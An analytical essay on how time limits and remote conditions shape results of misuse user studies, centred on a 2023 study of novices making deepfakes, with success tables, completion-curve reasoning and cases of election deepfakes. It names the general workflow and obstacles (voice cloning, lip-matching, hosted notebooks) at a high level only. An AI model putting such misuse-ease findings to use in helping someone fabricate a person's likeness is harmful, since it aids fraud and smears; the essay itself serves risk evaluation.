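# Remote, time-limited user studies of generative misuse: what a two-hour limit does to measured ability

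## The two-hour deepfake study and what studies of this kind measure

A misuse user study is an experiment in which researchers recruit people to attempt a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for one, and count how many succeed. The task might be making a deepfake, which is a recording of a real person fabricated or altered with machine learning, or it might be a computer exercise or laboratory procedure that resembles a step towards a weapon. The researchers want to know what people without special training can do with generative AI, the software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who run experiments on people using AI, and they note in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that such results increasingly inform decisions about releasing and regulating new models.

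Researchers often avoid testing the harmful act itself, for legal and ethical reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, describes the usual substitute, a "benign proxy task", such as culturing low-risk bacteria instead of dangerous ones. However, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that performance on a proxy does not always predict performance on the harmful task.

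Most safety testing leaves out users. A benchmark scores a model's answers to a fixed set of questions. In red-teaming, testers try to get harmful output from the model, and as Vaccaro and colleagues point out, they typically stop once they get it, so nobody learns whether an ordinary user could have done anything with it. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices access to large language models (the systems behind chatbots) on eight sets of biosecurity-related problems, and the models alone often outperformed the novices using them. A benchmark score would have overstated what those novices could achieve. Benchmarks can also understate what users can achieve, because a fixed question set doesn't capture a person's ability to combine several tools, discard a bad answer and try again.

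The simplest result of a misuse user study is absolute success, the share of participants who complete the task. If 30 of 100 people with AI succeed, absolute success is 30 per cent, but this doesn't measure how many would have succeeded without it. An uplift study adds a control group without AI to measure uplift, the difference that access to an AI system makes to people's performance. If 10 of 100 people in the control group succeed, the uplift is 20 percentage points, or a factor of three in the ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues prefer (performance with AI divided by performance without). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) used this design. Its 153 participants all went through the same training and were then randomly assigned to work in the laboratory with the internet alone or with the internet plus language models. Zhang used a similar comparison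 and found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet only (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

The field uses "uplift" more loosely than this. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), some organisations apply the word to any gain in human performance, others apply it only to help for bad actors, and OpenAI has applied it to improvements from one model version to the next. A figure labelled "uplift" may therefore come from a study with no control group, in which case it measures absolute success.

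For deepfakes, absolute success is reasonable to measure because the practical question is how many people can make one at all. Hardly any novice could make a stranger appear to speak a new sentence without AI tools, so a control group would score close to zero and the ratio between the two groups' success rates would be extremely large.

A time-limited study measures whether participants can finish a task within a fixed period. If someone is still working when time runs out, researchers know that success would have taken longer than the limit, but not how much longer, or whether it would have come at all. This differs from giving up, where the participant leaves early or stops trying. Researchers can still learn something from people who fall short by scoring milestones, which are steps towards the full task that count separately. For example, a usable voice recording is a milestone on the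 way to a talking video.

F(t) is the share of participants who have succeeded by time t. Plotted against time, it gives a completion curve that never falls. The curve levels off at a ceiling, which is the share who would succeed under the study's conditions if they had unlimited time. A study with a two-hour limit measures F(2 hours), one point on that curve. Readers can easily mistake this point for the ceiling, and the published figures from the best-documented deepfake study of this type include little that would prevent the mistake.

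### The 2023 study and its design

In *Can deepfakes be created by novice users?*, Mehta, Jagatap and colleagues (2023) studied whether people with no direct experience of making deepfakes could make one of an ordinary person. They knew of no earlier paper on the subject. The conference version, *Can Deepfakes be created on a whim?*, has the same results, and its title reflects their interest in speed.

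Each participant had to make a video in which Kevin, a member of the project, says, "Hello everyone, my name is Kevin and this is a Deepfake video". Kevin's face and lips had to follow the movements of another speaker, whose words had to come out in Kevin's voice. The researchers supplied three videos of Kevin talking, each about an hour long, and a clip of about six seconds in which the other speaker says the sentence. An attempt succeeded if the participant used a deepfake tool to make both the sound and the picture and then joined them. The researchers judged quality separately, so an unconvincing video could still count as a success.

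Participants came from a mailing list at the first author's university. The team sorted them by the courses they said they had taken:

- basic computer skills, meaning introductory computer science at most
- intermediate skills, meaning several computing courses but no machine learning
- advanced skills, meaning at least one machine-learning course
- digital media skills, meaning at least one course in visual effects

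The team invited 13 people for each group, 52 in all. Forty-one started the first session and 39 completed it, leaving groups of 10, 10, 11 and 8. Thirty-three of the 39 were under 27. Most (84.6 per cent) had heard of deepfakes before the recruitment email, and three had made or tried to make them for fun with free phone apps. They were novices with deepfakes, but the term poorly describes their general technical skill, since more than half had taken several computing courses. The paper does not break the success rates down by group, so readers cannot compare them to see how much that background mattered.

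The sessions ran over Zoom, with webcams on. Participants stuck for more than ten minutes could fill out a short form describing the problem, and a researcher would then meet them in a separate video room. The researchers suggested a direction but did not debug code or solve the whole problem for them. The success rates therefore measure what people can do with an adviser available, while a beginner working alone at home would have online forums and tutorials but no one assigned to help.

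The team paid participants $35 for the first session and $45 for the second, with a $10 bonus in each session for a complete fake with sound and picture. It wanted the money to reward people's time, keep them motivated and limit dropout. Participants who failed still received most of the available pay, and it is difficult to know how hard the bonus made anyone work.

Mehta and colleagues based the two-hour limit partly on a pilot with four people: two team members with experience of deep learning, and two people with a computer-science background but limited knowledge of machine learning. Three finished within an hour and a half without guidance, and the fourth finished within two hours with some help in debugging. The authors also cite earlier work in which certain deepfakes took less than six minutes, and they wanted to know how practical it is to make one "on a whim". If the worry is impulsive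 misuse, such as by a student who wants to humiliate a classmate that afternoon, success within two hours is close to what a study should measure. It is a much worse measure of what someone with a grudge could do in a free weekend.

### What participants produced

In the first, open-ended session, participants could use any tool they could find, from phone apps to research code, and any computer they had access to. For the second, the team invited the same people back to make the same fake with one prescribed program for cloning the voice and another for matching the lips to it. Both programs ran on a free Google service that gives every user similar hardware, and each came with a tutorial. Twenty-nine people took part, again with a two-hour limit.

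| Produced within two hours | Any tool (39 people) | Prescribed tools (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Audio and video | 9 (23.1%) | 17 (58.6%) |
| Video only | 6 (15.4%) | 0 |
| Audio only | 4 (10.3%) | 9 (31.0%) |
| Neither | 20 (51.3%) | 3 (10.3%) |

The samples are small. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 13 to 38 per cent for 9 successes in 39, and from about 41 to 75 per cent for 17 in 29. These intervals don't account for the effects of who signed up or of the two-hour limit.

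The partial results indicate roughly how far people got. In the open-ended session, 19 of the 39 produced at least one component, some starting with the face and others with the voice. The method prescribed in the second session fixed the order: clone the voice, cut a piece of video to the same length, then match the lips to the sound. That explains why nobody in that session ended with video alone. The nine people with only audio had completed the first stage and either were still working on the later ones when their two hours ended or had stopped trying. The published figures do not separate these two groups.

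The results also don't show how far the 20 people who produced neither component in the first session got. Mehta and colleagues write that most participants made headway, which seems at odds with a table in which just over half produced neither component. Both can be true if headway includes finding a suitable tool or getting it half working. Finer milestones would have settled the matter. The paper does report that 60 per cent of participants stayed motivated throughout the open-ended session, while the other 40 per cent lost motivation for reasons such as long debugging and a lack of coding knowledge. Some became keener as they went on.

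The requests for help best show where the time went. Of the 28 requests in the open-ended session, ten were about debugging on the Google service, four about debugging on the participant's own machine, four about identifying a tool, three about tools that took a long time to run, and two about media editing. The other five were general queries. The second session had 15 requests, ten of them again about the Google service. Some obstacles were mundane, such as trouble with the Safari browser, which several people resolved by switching to Chrome.

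The two-hour deepfake study concludes that finding the right tool is the main challenge, followed by getting it to work, citing the rise from 23.1 per cent in the first session to 58.6 per cent in the second. Pilot participants had the same complaint. But the rise does not fully support that conclusion, because those who returned had already spent two hours on the same task, with the same footage and sentence, so they had practice as well as better tools. They also had tutorials and more uniform hardware, and ten people from the first session did not return. A cleaner test would have randomly assigned newcomers to one condition or the other. Knowing which tool to use probably helped a great deal, but the study cannot show how much of the 35-point difference it accounts for.

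### How good the fakes were

According to the abstract, detection software classified 80 per cent of the deepfakes as fake, and human examiners classified all of them as fake. Both figures need explanation, and the two sessions differ.

The team ran the videos from the open-ended session through a detection service that combines four algorithms, each of which gives a score from 0 to 100, where 100 means fake. The service flagged 53.3 per cent of the videos as fake and 26.7 per cent as suspicious, and the abstract adds the two figures together. The remaining 20 per cent passed. These percentages match 8, 4 and 3 of the 15 videos that participants made. One of the least suspicious videos in the study was made without a deepfake generator. A student with a digital media background altered the lip movements by hand in ordinary editing software, and the best of the four algorithms gave the video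 a score of 7.

Five unpaid examiners in their twenties then reviewed the results. With the sound off, they mistook two of the videos for real ones. With the picture off, they judged that about 65 per cent of the audio sounded human but not like Kevin, about 35 per cent sounded vaguely like him, and none sounded similar to him. With sound and picture together, they found that only 15 per cent of the videos were even vaguely in sync and none were realistic enough to pass. The most common fault was in the lips. The paper reports that 69 per cent of videos had no distortion around the mouth, but its percentages for facial distortion fit a count out of all 39 participants rather than the 15 who had a video. If so, the mouth was distorted in 12 of the 15 videos.

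The prescribed tools gave better and more consistent results. The detection service rated every video suspicious, though its algorithms' scores varied widely, from 95 to 99 for one and from 17 to 32 for two others. All the examiners agreed that the silent videos looked realistic and undistorted, that the voice sounded vaguely like Kevin, and that the lips were slightly out of sync in places when they looked very carefully. They still classified every complete video as fake.

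That last figure is weaker evidence than it seems. The examiners knew that the videos might be fake, and the authors mention no genuine clips of Kevin mixed in among them, so we can't tell how often the same five people would have called a real recording fake. Anyone who played a complete video with the sound on also heard Kevin announce that it was a deepfake. The announcement was a sensible precaution against the clips doing harm later, but it almost certainly biased the examiners.

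The success rates for the two sessions count clips of quite different quality as "created a deepfake." Successes in the first session were often distorted faces with a stranger's voice, while in the second they were clips whose picture five suspicious viewers found realistic. A stricter standard would have lowered the first rate far more than the second.

### The limitations the authors state

Mehta and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their design. Their participants were young adults in undergraduate or graduate study, and the team sorted them by self-reported coursework. All the footage showed Kevin looking straight into the camera, which is ideal for making fakes but may not be available in real life. Operating systems, hardware and internet speed held some participants back. Self-reports suffer from biases such as the wish to give a socially acceptable answer.

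The authors also name the time limit as a factor that can "inhibit the results". Their only evidence is that many participants reported in the survey after the session that they "would be able to create the fakes if more time was provided". The authors do not say how many participants reported this, which session they were in, how much more time they had in mind, or whether they had already finished one component. They also do not give completion times for the people who succeeded, although the survey asked everyone how long each step had taken. They report only an average split of about 56 per cent of the time on video, 26 per cent on audio and 20 per cent on everything else, which adds up to slightly more than 100 per cent. Without individual times, readers cannot tell whether the nine successes came early or in the last few minutes.

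For future work, the authors propose a larger and more diverse sample, a longer session, and a comparison of the novices' fakes with those of experts who have no time limit. They conclude that making a deepfake is simple enough for a novice "given adequate tools and time". They tested the tools in the second session but did not vary the time in either session.

### Why the success rates are now history

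Deepfake tools have changed a good deal since the study, most of all for voice, the half of the task where Kevin's imitators did worst. No participant in the open-ended session produced a voice that the examiners called similar to his, even with three hours of his speech to work from. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, used a commercial web service to make 40 voice clones from about four minutes of recordings each, and found that such clones can sound as real to listeners as human voices. They cleaned the audio and regenerated faulty takes, as a careful forger would, so their clones are close to the best the service could do. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested likeness directly. Listeners took a cloned voice and its original for the same person about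 80 per cent of the time, and recognised a cloned voice as AI-generated only about 60 per cent of the time.

The evidence on speed and ease is weaker. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study of publicly shared models for making fake images of particular people, found many whose makers cited as few as 20 photographs. It also found a video tutorial that advertised the process as taking as little as 15 minutes. These are the makers' own claims, and they concern still images. The European police agency Europol, as reported in Biometric Update's *Generative AI lowering barrier to digital crime*, describes voice cloning and live video deepfakes as easily accessible without great technical skill. A forecast in Fortune (2025) goes further, describing the technical barrier for consumers as lowered "almost to zero", with polished sound and video in minutes. These sources all suggest that deepfakes are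 becoming quick or easy to make, but none provides a new count of how many novices succeed.

The rates of 23.1 and 58.6 per cent therefore describe a particular generation of software, much of it research code that participants had to debug before it would run, and are not reliable estimates of a novice's odds of making a deepfake today. The measurement problem would arise with any tool, because the time limit stops people who are still working. It now affects studies of harder tasks, such as the biology problems on which Zhang gave participants up to 13 hours.

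## The argument that two hours is too short

Mehta and colleagues suspected that their time limit had lowered their results, and many of their participants told them so. Whether the limit distorted the results depends on what the reader thinks the success rate measures.

### One completion curve and three readings of it

Imagine that each participant has a finishing time T, the number of hours they would need to succeed if they could keep working under the study's conditions. T is infinite for someone who would never succeed. The completion curve is then

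F(t) = the share of participants whose T is t or less.

Readers can take a two-hour success rate for any of three quantities:

- F(2), the share who succeed within two hours
- F(m), the share who succeed within m hours, where m is the time a real misuser would spend
- the ceiling, the share with a finite T, who would succeed sooner or later

In the deepfake study, nine of 39 people finished within two hours using any tool they liked. Apart from sampling error, that rate is a correct measurement of F(2). It underestimates the ceiling if anyone would have succeeded later, and as an estimate of F(m) it can be wrong in either direction. It is probably too low for someone willing to spend a week on a deepfake, whose m is far above 2, and too high for someone who would lose interest after forty minutes, whose m is about 0.67.

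Mehta and colleagues did not publish individual finishing times, so nobody can draw their curve. A study of a harmless task gives an idea of what one looks like. Neil, Mungara and colleagues (2025), in *It Should Be Easy but*, watched 21 computer-science master's students use unfamiliar programs for storing passwords and access keys securely. Each student had 30 minutes to store a password and retrieve it, and another 30 minutes to pass the stored password to a small piece of software. The researchers published every finishing time, which gives these running totals:

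| Minutes since the start | Stored and retrieved the password | Passed it to the software |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 (14%) | 4 (19%) |
| 10 | 11 (52%) | 7 (33%) |
| 15 | 16 (76%) | 10 (48%) |
| 20 | 18 (86%) | 12 (57%) |
| 25 | 21 (100%) | 16 (76%) |
| 30 | 21 (100%) | 18 (86%) |

Everyone had stored and retrieved the password before the 24th minute, so the limit did not affect the success rate for that task. Participants were still succeeding at passing the password to the software near the end, with two of the 18 successes in the last minute and a half. With a 15-minute limit, the researchers would have reported a success rate of 48 per cent for a task that at least 86 per cent of participants could complete. The average time they give for this task, 16 minutes 18 seconds, matches the individual times only if the three people who ran out of time are counted as finishing at exactly 30 minutes.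 The true average must be longer, or undefined if any of the three would never have finished.

Successes are also easier to interpret than failures, as Michael Kane, a specialist in test validity, explains in a chapter of Margolis and Feinberg's *Integrating Timing Considerations to Improve Testing Practices* (2020). Someone who performs a task well can almost certainly do it, but a poor performance may be due to inability, faulty equipment, poor health, little motivation or too little time. Nine people made a complete deepfake, but many of the 30 who did not may also have been capable of it.

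Kane calls the gap between a person's score with unlimited time and their score under the limit a time-limit error. An error that is the same for everyone doesn't affect comparisons between people, but it does distort a score read as an absolute level of ability, which is how people read "23.1 per cent of novices can make a deepfake".

### The argument in four premises

The case that two hours is too short needs four premises:

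1. Some of the people who failed were still advancing when time ran out.
2. They would have carried on if the session had continued.
3. More work would have ended in success.
4. The people whom the participants stand for have that extra time.

If the first three hold, the ceiling is higher than F(2). Showing that the study understates real misuse also requires the fourth, because a higher ceiling makes no difference to someone who has only two hours.

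Each premise may be true of only some people, and the size of the understatement depends on how many people meet all of them. To take invented numbers, suppose that 15 of the 30 who failed in the open-ended session were still advancing, that ten of those would have carried on, and that five of the ten would have finished. The success rate would rise from 23 to 36 per cent. That is a substantial correction, but much smaller than a reader might expect on hearing that half of those who failed were "still working on it".

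### Testing the argument on the people who failed

The partial results are the best evidence that people were still making progress. Ten of the 39 participants in the open-ended session had one of the two components, six with video and four with audio. If all ten had finished, 19 of the 39 participants, or 49 per cent, would have succeeded.

But someone with one component wasn't always close to finishing. Five of the 15 people who made a video used phone apps, and Mehta and colleagues note that the most easily available apps had limited uses, such as putting a face on a clip with a fixed soundtrack. Someone with such a clip might have needed only a voice recording and some editing, or might have had to start again with another tool. The paper does not match tools to outcomes, so we can't tell how many people were in each situation.

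The other 20 had neither component, and some of them may have been close to a first result. The requests for help suggest that a good deal of work was unfinished. Fourteen of the 28 were about debugging, so the person had already found a tool and was trying to make it run. Another three (10.7 per cent) were about a tool that was taking a long time. But these are counts of requests, so one participant could account for several. The paper also does not report when in the session the requests came, and a bug reported after 30 minutes is weak evidence of what the person was doing at the end.

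The case is stronger for the session with prescribed tools, where nine of the 12 people who failed had partly finished the task, compared with a third in the open-ended session. All nine had already cloned the voice, and their tutorials covered the next step. If they had all finished, the success rate would have been 26 in 29, or 90 per cent.

Forty per cent of participants in the open-ended session, about 16 people, reported losing motivation, which may have kept some from carrying on. The paper does not report how many of them failed, but about 23 people stayed motivated, and at most nine of those succeeded. At least 14 of the 30 who failed therefore stayed motivated to the end, so roughly half of the failures or more had some other cause.

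It is hard to know what the other 16 would have done. Only two of the 41 people who started the session left early, one of them for fear of downloading malicious software. However, everyone was being paid to attend, and a person can stay in a Zoom call without trying very hard. Some who lost motivation may still have kept working. Participants, who were offered a $10 bonus, also had less reason to persist than many misusers, who may hold a grudge or hope to steal a large sum. But a teenager who wants to make a cruel joke may have less patience than a student who has agreed to spend two hours on a research task.

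Whether more time would have led to success depends on what was holding people up. Someone waiting for a slow program would probably have got a result by waiting longer. Someone debugging might have been one corrected line away from success, or might have lacked the knowledge to fix the problem. Participants who lost motivation gave both long debugging and a lack of coding or machine-learning knowledge as reasons. An extra hour helps more with debugging than with missing knowledge.

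The return visit provides some evidence that two hours is too short. Seventeen people completed the fake with the prescribed tools, but only nine people had completed it in the open-ended session, so at least eight failed at first and succeeded later. However, they had been given the names of two suitable programs and a tutorial for each as well as another two hours, and we don't know how many would have succeeded with the extra time alone.

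People may also achieve less per hour as a session goes on, because they tire. *Cognitive Endurance, Talent Selection, and the Labor Market Returns to Human Capital* (2023) found that students did worse on questions that came later in a long exam. The decline appeared even in the first half of the testing day, when they were probably not short of time. Fatigue is a reason to doubt that people would achieve twice as much in a four-hour session as in a two-hour one, but it matters less if they work for two hours on each of several evenings.

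The ceiling in both sessions was probably higher than the published rate, but the evidence does not support a particular figure for either.

### How a time limit lowers the success rate

Setup time probably has the largest effect. Before anyone can make a fake, they have to find a suitable program, check that their computer can run it, install it and learn what files it needs. Mehta and colleagues mention that many deepfake tools ran only on Windows, needed a particular type of graphics processor or required downloads of several gigabytes. Most of this work has to be done only once. If setup takes 90 minutes and making the fake takes 40, a first attempt misses a two-hour limit by ten minutes, but the same person could make another fake the next day in well under an hour. A study of first attempts is therefore a poor guide to what someone who intends to make many fakes can do.

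Some methods also need long computation, which a participant cannot speed up. Someone without a time limit can leave a long job running overnight. In a two-hour session, even a skilled participant cannot use a method that needs three hours of processing, so participants who know the limit have a reason to choose quicker methods, which may give worse results. The student who altered Kevin's lip movements by hand made one of the least suspicious videos in the study, using a process that Mehta and colleagues describe as extremely time-consuming.

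Learning has a similar effect. A beginner may spend an hour learning what the error messages mean without completing any of the task, but the next hour will go better. For a group of novices, the completion curve may rise slowly at first and then steepen. A limit that falls just before the steep part makes the group look much less able than it would an hour later.

People also lose time to dead ends. In the password study, passing the stored password to the software took a single command. One participant managed it in 64 seconds, while three had not found the command after 30 minutes. Sixteen of the 21 participants tried a method that the instructions did not recommend or looked for help elsewhere, and all of them took more than five minutes. Four of the other five finished in under five minutes. The detours were partly a result of the delay, since people who are stuck have a reason to try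 something else. Even so, the range shows how much luck can affect whether someone finishes in time, because two people of equal ability may open different search results and finish half an hour apart.

Finally, a deadline changes how people work. Exam researchers call the effect of a time limit on performance "speededness", and *Methods for Measuring Speededness* (Cintron, 2021) lists rushing and random guessing among its signs. Neil and colleagues thought their limit might have caused stress or led participants to skip steps, even though they stopped the clock for questions and breaks and paid people for their time regardless of the result. In a deepfake session, a rushed participant might skim the instructions, miss a requirement and spend twenty minutes on the resulting error.

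Deadlines can also help, since people who know they have two hours may concentrate better than people with a free weekend. The foreword to Margolis and Feinberg describes a good time limit as one that encourages a reasonable pace without harming performance. This complicates the completion curve, because the share of people who succeed within two hours may depend on whether they know they must stop then. Someone who has all week might spend the first evening reading, and so do worse at the two-hour mark but better in the end.

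The scoring makes all of these effects larger. The deepfake task has one main outcome, so a participant who needs five more minutes counts as a failure in the headline rate, just like one who never found a tool. In an exam with 100 questions, a candidate who runs out of time loses a few marks.

### Where the limit came from

The pilot could not show whether two hours was enough for novices, because two of its four participants were team members with experience of deep learning. All four finished in two hours, but only nine of the study's 39 participants did.

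The pilot group of four was also very small. Even if the participants had been just like that group, four successes in four attempts would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 40 to 100 per cent for the true success rate. One of the four needed help with debugging and took up to two hours, which suggested that people with less experience would need longer.

Two hours was still a defensible limit for Mehta and colleagues, who were studying deepfakes made on a whim and so didn't need most people to finish. Their pilot showed that the task could be done in the time, which was all they needed to know, but did not measure how many novices would still be working at the end.

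### Why the two sessions don't isolate time

The rise in the success rate from 23.1 to 58.6 per cent between the two sessions is not clear evidence that two hours is too short. Returning participants had spent four hours on the task by the end of the second session, so the extra time could explain the rise. But the limit was two hours in both sessions, so the tools, rather than the limit, may have held participants back in the first.

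Neither argument works, because tools, tutorials, hardware and practice all changed together, and ten participants dropped out. To measure the effect of the time limit, researchers would have to vary it and keep everything else the same.

Dropout alone cannot account for the increase. If all ten absentees had returned and failed, the rate would have been 17 in 39, or 44 per cent, still nearly twice the earlier figure. The least experienced people did not leave in unusual numbers either. The group with basic computer skills shrank from ten to seven, the intermediate group from ten to nine, the advanced group from 11 to seven and the digital media group from eight to six. Those who returned may still have been keener or more confident than those who did not, a difference that coursework would not show.

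The effects of tools and time are also difficult to separate, even in principle, because giving someone the name of a suitable program saves them the time they would have spent looking for it. For a participant who would have needed an hour to find the right tools alone, two hours with prescribed tools are worth roughly three hours in the open-ended session, so the apparent effect of better tools is an effect of time saved. Other participants would never have found the tools, and no extension would have had the same result for them. The 35-point increase presumably comes from participants of both kinds.

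The tools that people chose in the open-ended session give some evidence of which kind was more common. Nine of those who made a fake voice had found the same voice-cloning software that the team later prescribed, so novices could find it within two hours. Only one of the 15 people who made a video had used the prescribed lip-matching program. Yet the success rate rose from 33 to 90 per cent for audio and only from 38 to 59 per cent for video. If finding the tool had been the only obstacle, we would expect video to have gained more. The comparison is imperfect because participants in the later session had to finish the voice before they could start on the lips, but it is consistent with the idea that instructions and practice mattered as much as knowing which programs to use.

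### How much time a misuser has

The remaining premise concerns people outside the study. Kane distinguishes tests of speed, tests of knowledge in which speed should not matter, and tests of tasks that have a natural deadline, such as landing an aircraft or treating a stroke. A person doing a task with a natural deadline has to be fast enough to meet it, but gains nothing by being faster. A test of such a task is realistic if its time limit roughly matches the real deadline, and less so if the limit is much tighter or looser. Misuse fits this third category fairly well, but the deadline varies with the misuser.

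A student who quarrels with a classmate in the afternoon and wants to post a humiliating video that evening has perhaps three or four hours, and may lose interest or calm down much sooner. For this student, a two-hour limit is about right, and the share of people who would succeed given a month is irrelevant. The measured success rate might even be too high, since participants were paid to continue past the point when an angry teenager would have stopped.

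A hoaxer who wants to influence tomorrow's vote has to finish the fake in time to distribute it before the election. They might work on it for eight or ten hours, so a two-hour limit is somewhat short for this case, though not absurdly so.

Some hoaxes take much less than two hours to make. Before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, a robocall in a voice like Joe Biden's urged Democrats not to vote. According to PolitiFact, the magician who made the recording said it took him less than 20 minutes and cost $1. Ramer (2024) reported in *The voice in a robocall sounded like Biden* that a political consultant was behind the scheme. The magician was paid $150 for the job. Hiring someone removes most of the time problem because the person who wants the hoax doesn't have to learn how to make it. A study of unaided novices would miss this route, however long the sessions were.

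The robocall also had no picture, so the deepfake study would have counted it as audio only, not as a complete deepfake. The relevant results for a telephone hoax are therefore how many people produced a fake voice within two hours, which was 13 of 39 when they could use any tool and 26 of 29 with prescribed tools. Here, the definition of success changes the result more than any plausible extension of the time limit would. However, these figures count any kind of synthetic voice, and the voices from the open-ended session rarely sounded like Kevin.

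A fraudster who wants to impersonate a company director on video can take weeks. They can return to a problem the next day, leave programs running overnight, practise on people they don't intend to defraud, buy better software and switch methods. All four premises are plausible for this person, so the two-hour rate is best read as a minimum for novices with the study's tools. We can't tell from it how much higher the true rate is.

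Organised groups may have as much time as they want. *Russia-Linked AI Fakes Steal Real Americans' Identities To Target Democratic Senate Candidates* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that a video attacking a US Senate candidate before the November 2026 midterm elections first appeared on an account created about a month earlier. Researchers tied the video to a Russian influence network that had been active in the 2024 election. *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (Meduza, 2026) describes a longer campaign against Democratic candidates, which US intelligence attributes to Russia. Even a generous estimate of the ceiling would not apply to such a network, because its members have experience as well as time, while the study's participants represent people who have never made a deepfake.

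The premise that misusers have more time is therefore false or unimportant for the impulsive student, partly true for the hoaxer, and true for the patient fraudster. Mehta and colleagues had the impulsive student in mind. Readers mainly worried about fraud should give the two-hour limit much more weight as a source of error.

### What made success easier than it would be at home

The study differed from real misuse in more than its short time limit, and several of the other differences probably raised the success rate. The most obvious is that researchers helped participants, since being told which of three possible approaches to pursue can save an hour. The paper does not report how many of the nine people who succeeded in the open-ended session had asked for help. Without help, some of them might not have finished.

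Participants also received all the material they needed. A misuser would have to collect footage of the victim, which is easy if the victim is a politician but may be slow or impossible if the victim is a private person with few videos online. They would also have to record a speaker or produce the words another way. The study did not count this time, so a two-hour session corresponds to a somewhat longer period in real life.

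According to Mehta and colleagues, Kevin's front-facing footage also made the fakes considerably easier to produce. Holiday videos in which the victim turns away, laughs or stands in poor light would have caused more failures and worse results, and extra time would not necessarily have fixed this.

Participants also had less to fear than a real misuser. Kevin belonged to the project, the university's ethics board had approved the work, and nobody had to hide what they were doing or worry about the police. Participants also knew that a research team considered the task possible, which would help someone decide whether to keep trying after an hour of error messages.

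These advantages matter most for the impulsive student, who has no adviser or prepared folder of video. For such a student the time limit was about right but the conditions were too favourable, so 23.1 per cent was probably an overestimate for novices with the tools of 2023. A patient fraudster can make up for lacking many of these advantages by searching for footage, reading forums and trying again, so in that case the short time limit is likely to be the larger source of error.

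The standard of success had the greatest effect, because a video counted whether or not it looked like Kevin. The examiners found a face resembling his in 25.6 per cent of the videos from the open-ended session, but that percentage matches ten of the 39 participants, so it probably means ten of the 15 videos. In some of the others, the second speaker's eyes or mouth appeared under Kevin's hair or above his beard. If success had required a complete video that the examiners accepted as real, the rate would have been zero in both sessions.

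Whether the strict standard is right depends on the harm. A fraudster's video has to convince a particular person who may know the victim's face and voice, while a smear can do damage with a less convincing video. Another video that researchers linked to the Russian network used the name and photograph of a former intern in a false story about Sherrod Brown, a Senate candidate in Ohio. Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, called it a "fairly low-tech fake" in comments that IBTimes UK reported, but the former intern still described it as very damaging.

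The gap between the two standards has also narrowed since 2023. In *DF26* (2026), volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, labelled short sets of videos as real or fake. They recognised only 52.6 per cent of the fakes in a new collection, against 74.5 and 69.8 per cent in two related ones, and correctly labelled about three-quarters of the real videos in each. The researchers did not ask novices to make the fakes, so the result does not show how many people could produce one in two hours. But it suggests that a novice who gets a current tool to run has a much better chance of fooling somebody than the participants who imitated Kevin.

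## What remote sessions add to the error

Mehta and colleagues ran both deepfake sessions by video call to comply with local health advice. Participants worked away from the researchers, on whatever computer and connection they had. This can raise or lower the measured success rate. Poor equipment takes up some of the limited time. Staff cannot see much of the help or distraction a participant gets. Some people never turn up or leave early, which changes who is counted.

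| What happens in a remote session | Likely effect on the success rate |
|---|---|
| A slow computer or connection uses up working time | Lowers it |
| Interruptions at home take the participant's attention | Lowers it |
| A friend or chatbot helps without the researchers' knowledge | Raises it |
| People who would have failed stay away, and the researchers leave them out of the count | Raises it |
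| Experienced people describe themselves as beginners | Raises the apparent rate for beginners |

### Time lost to equipment

Some deepfake tools required downloads of several gigabytes. A 4.5-gigabyte file takes about an hour to download at 10 megabits per second and about six minutes at 100. Suppose two equally able participants each need 80 minutes for the rest of the task. The one with the fast connection finishes after 86 minutes. The other would need 140 minutes, so the two-hour limit records a failure. The score doesn't distinguish time spent waiting for a download from time spent not knowing what to do. The actual lost time may be smaller, since a participant can read a tutorial while the file downloads.

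The delay changes the result only for people near the limit, which in this example means those whose other work takes between 60 and 114 minutes. Someone with 40 minutes of other work succeeds on either connection, and someone with five hours of it fails on either. The same delay matters less in a longer session, because an hour is half of a two-hour session but only an eighth of an eight-hour one.

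Slow equipment also limits misuse outside the study. The impulsive student has to use the computer in the room, so correcting the success rate for failures caused by a slow computer would exaggerate the risk from that student. This holds only if participants' equipment resembles that of the people they represent, which recruiting through a university mailing list does not guarantee. The patient fraudster can wait or borrow a faster machine, so for the fraudster the hour lost to slow equipment is a measurement error.

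*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a framework that has not yet been piloted, recommends checking and recording participants' technical setup before the study begins. The record is useful because researchers can then see whether people with weak machines failed more often. Turning those people away is harder to justify in a misuse study, because it gives a cleaner measure of skill but a worse estimate of how many people could make a deepfake with the equipment they own. The framework also recommends logging active and idle time, which would show how much of the two hours participants spent waiting.

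### What the hosted notebooks equalised

In the second deepfake session, both prescribed programs ran in hosted notebooks, which are web pages that let a user run a program step by step on a remote computer, in this case Google's. Everyone had access to similar hardware, and nobody needed Windows or a powerful graphics processor of their own. This seems to have removed some obstacles. In the open-ended session, seven of the 28 requests for help were about debugging on the participant's own machine or about a tool that was slow to run, compared with none of the 15 requests in the second session.

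Participants' browsers, connections and familiarity with notebooks still varied. Some lost time to the trouble with Safari, and everyone had to move clips to and from Google's service over their own connection. Participants made ten requests about debugging on the service in each session, but the second session had ten fewer people, so the rate rose from about 26 to 34 requests per 100 participants. It may have risen only because everyone was using the service in the second session.

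Participants could already use hosted notebooks in the first session if they found them, and the ten requests show that some did. Mehta and colleagues credit the 23.1 per cent success rate to developers who had put their tools on the service with detailed instructions. Because some participants had already had better hardware, it can explain only part of the later rise to 58.6 per cent.

### Help and distraction out of sight

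The webcams would have shown a participant leaving the desk or turning to talk to somebody, but not messaging a friend or watching a football match in another window. Distraction lowers the success rate and secret help raises it, so without a record of what was on the screen it is hard to say whether the measured rate is too high or too low.

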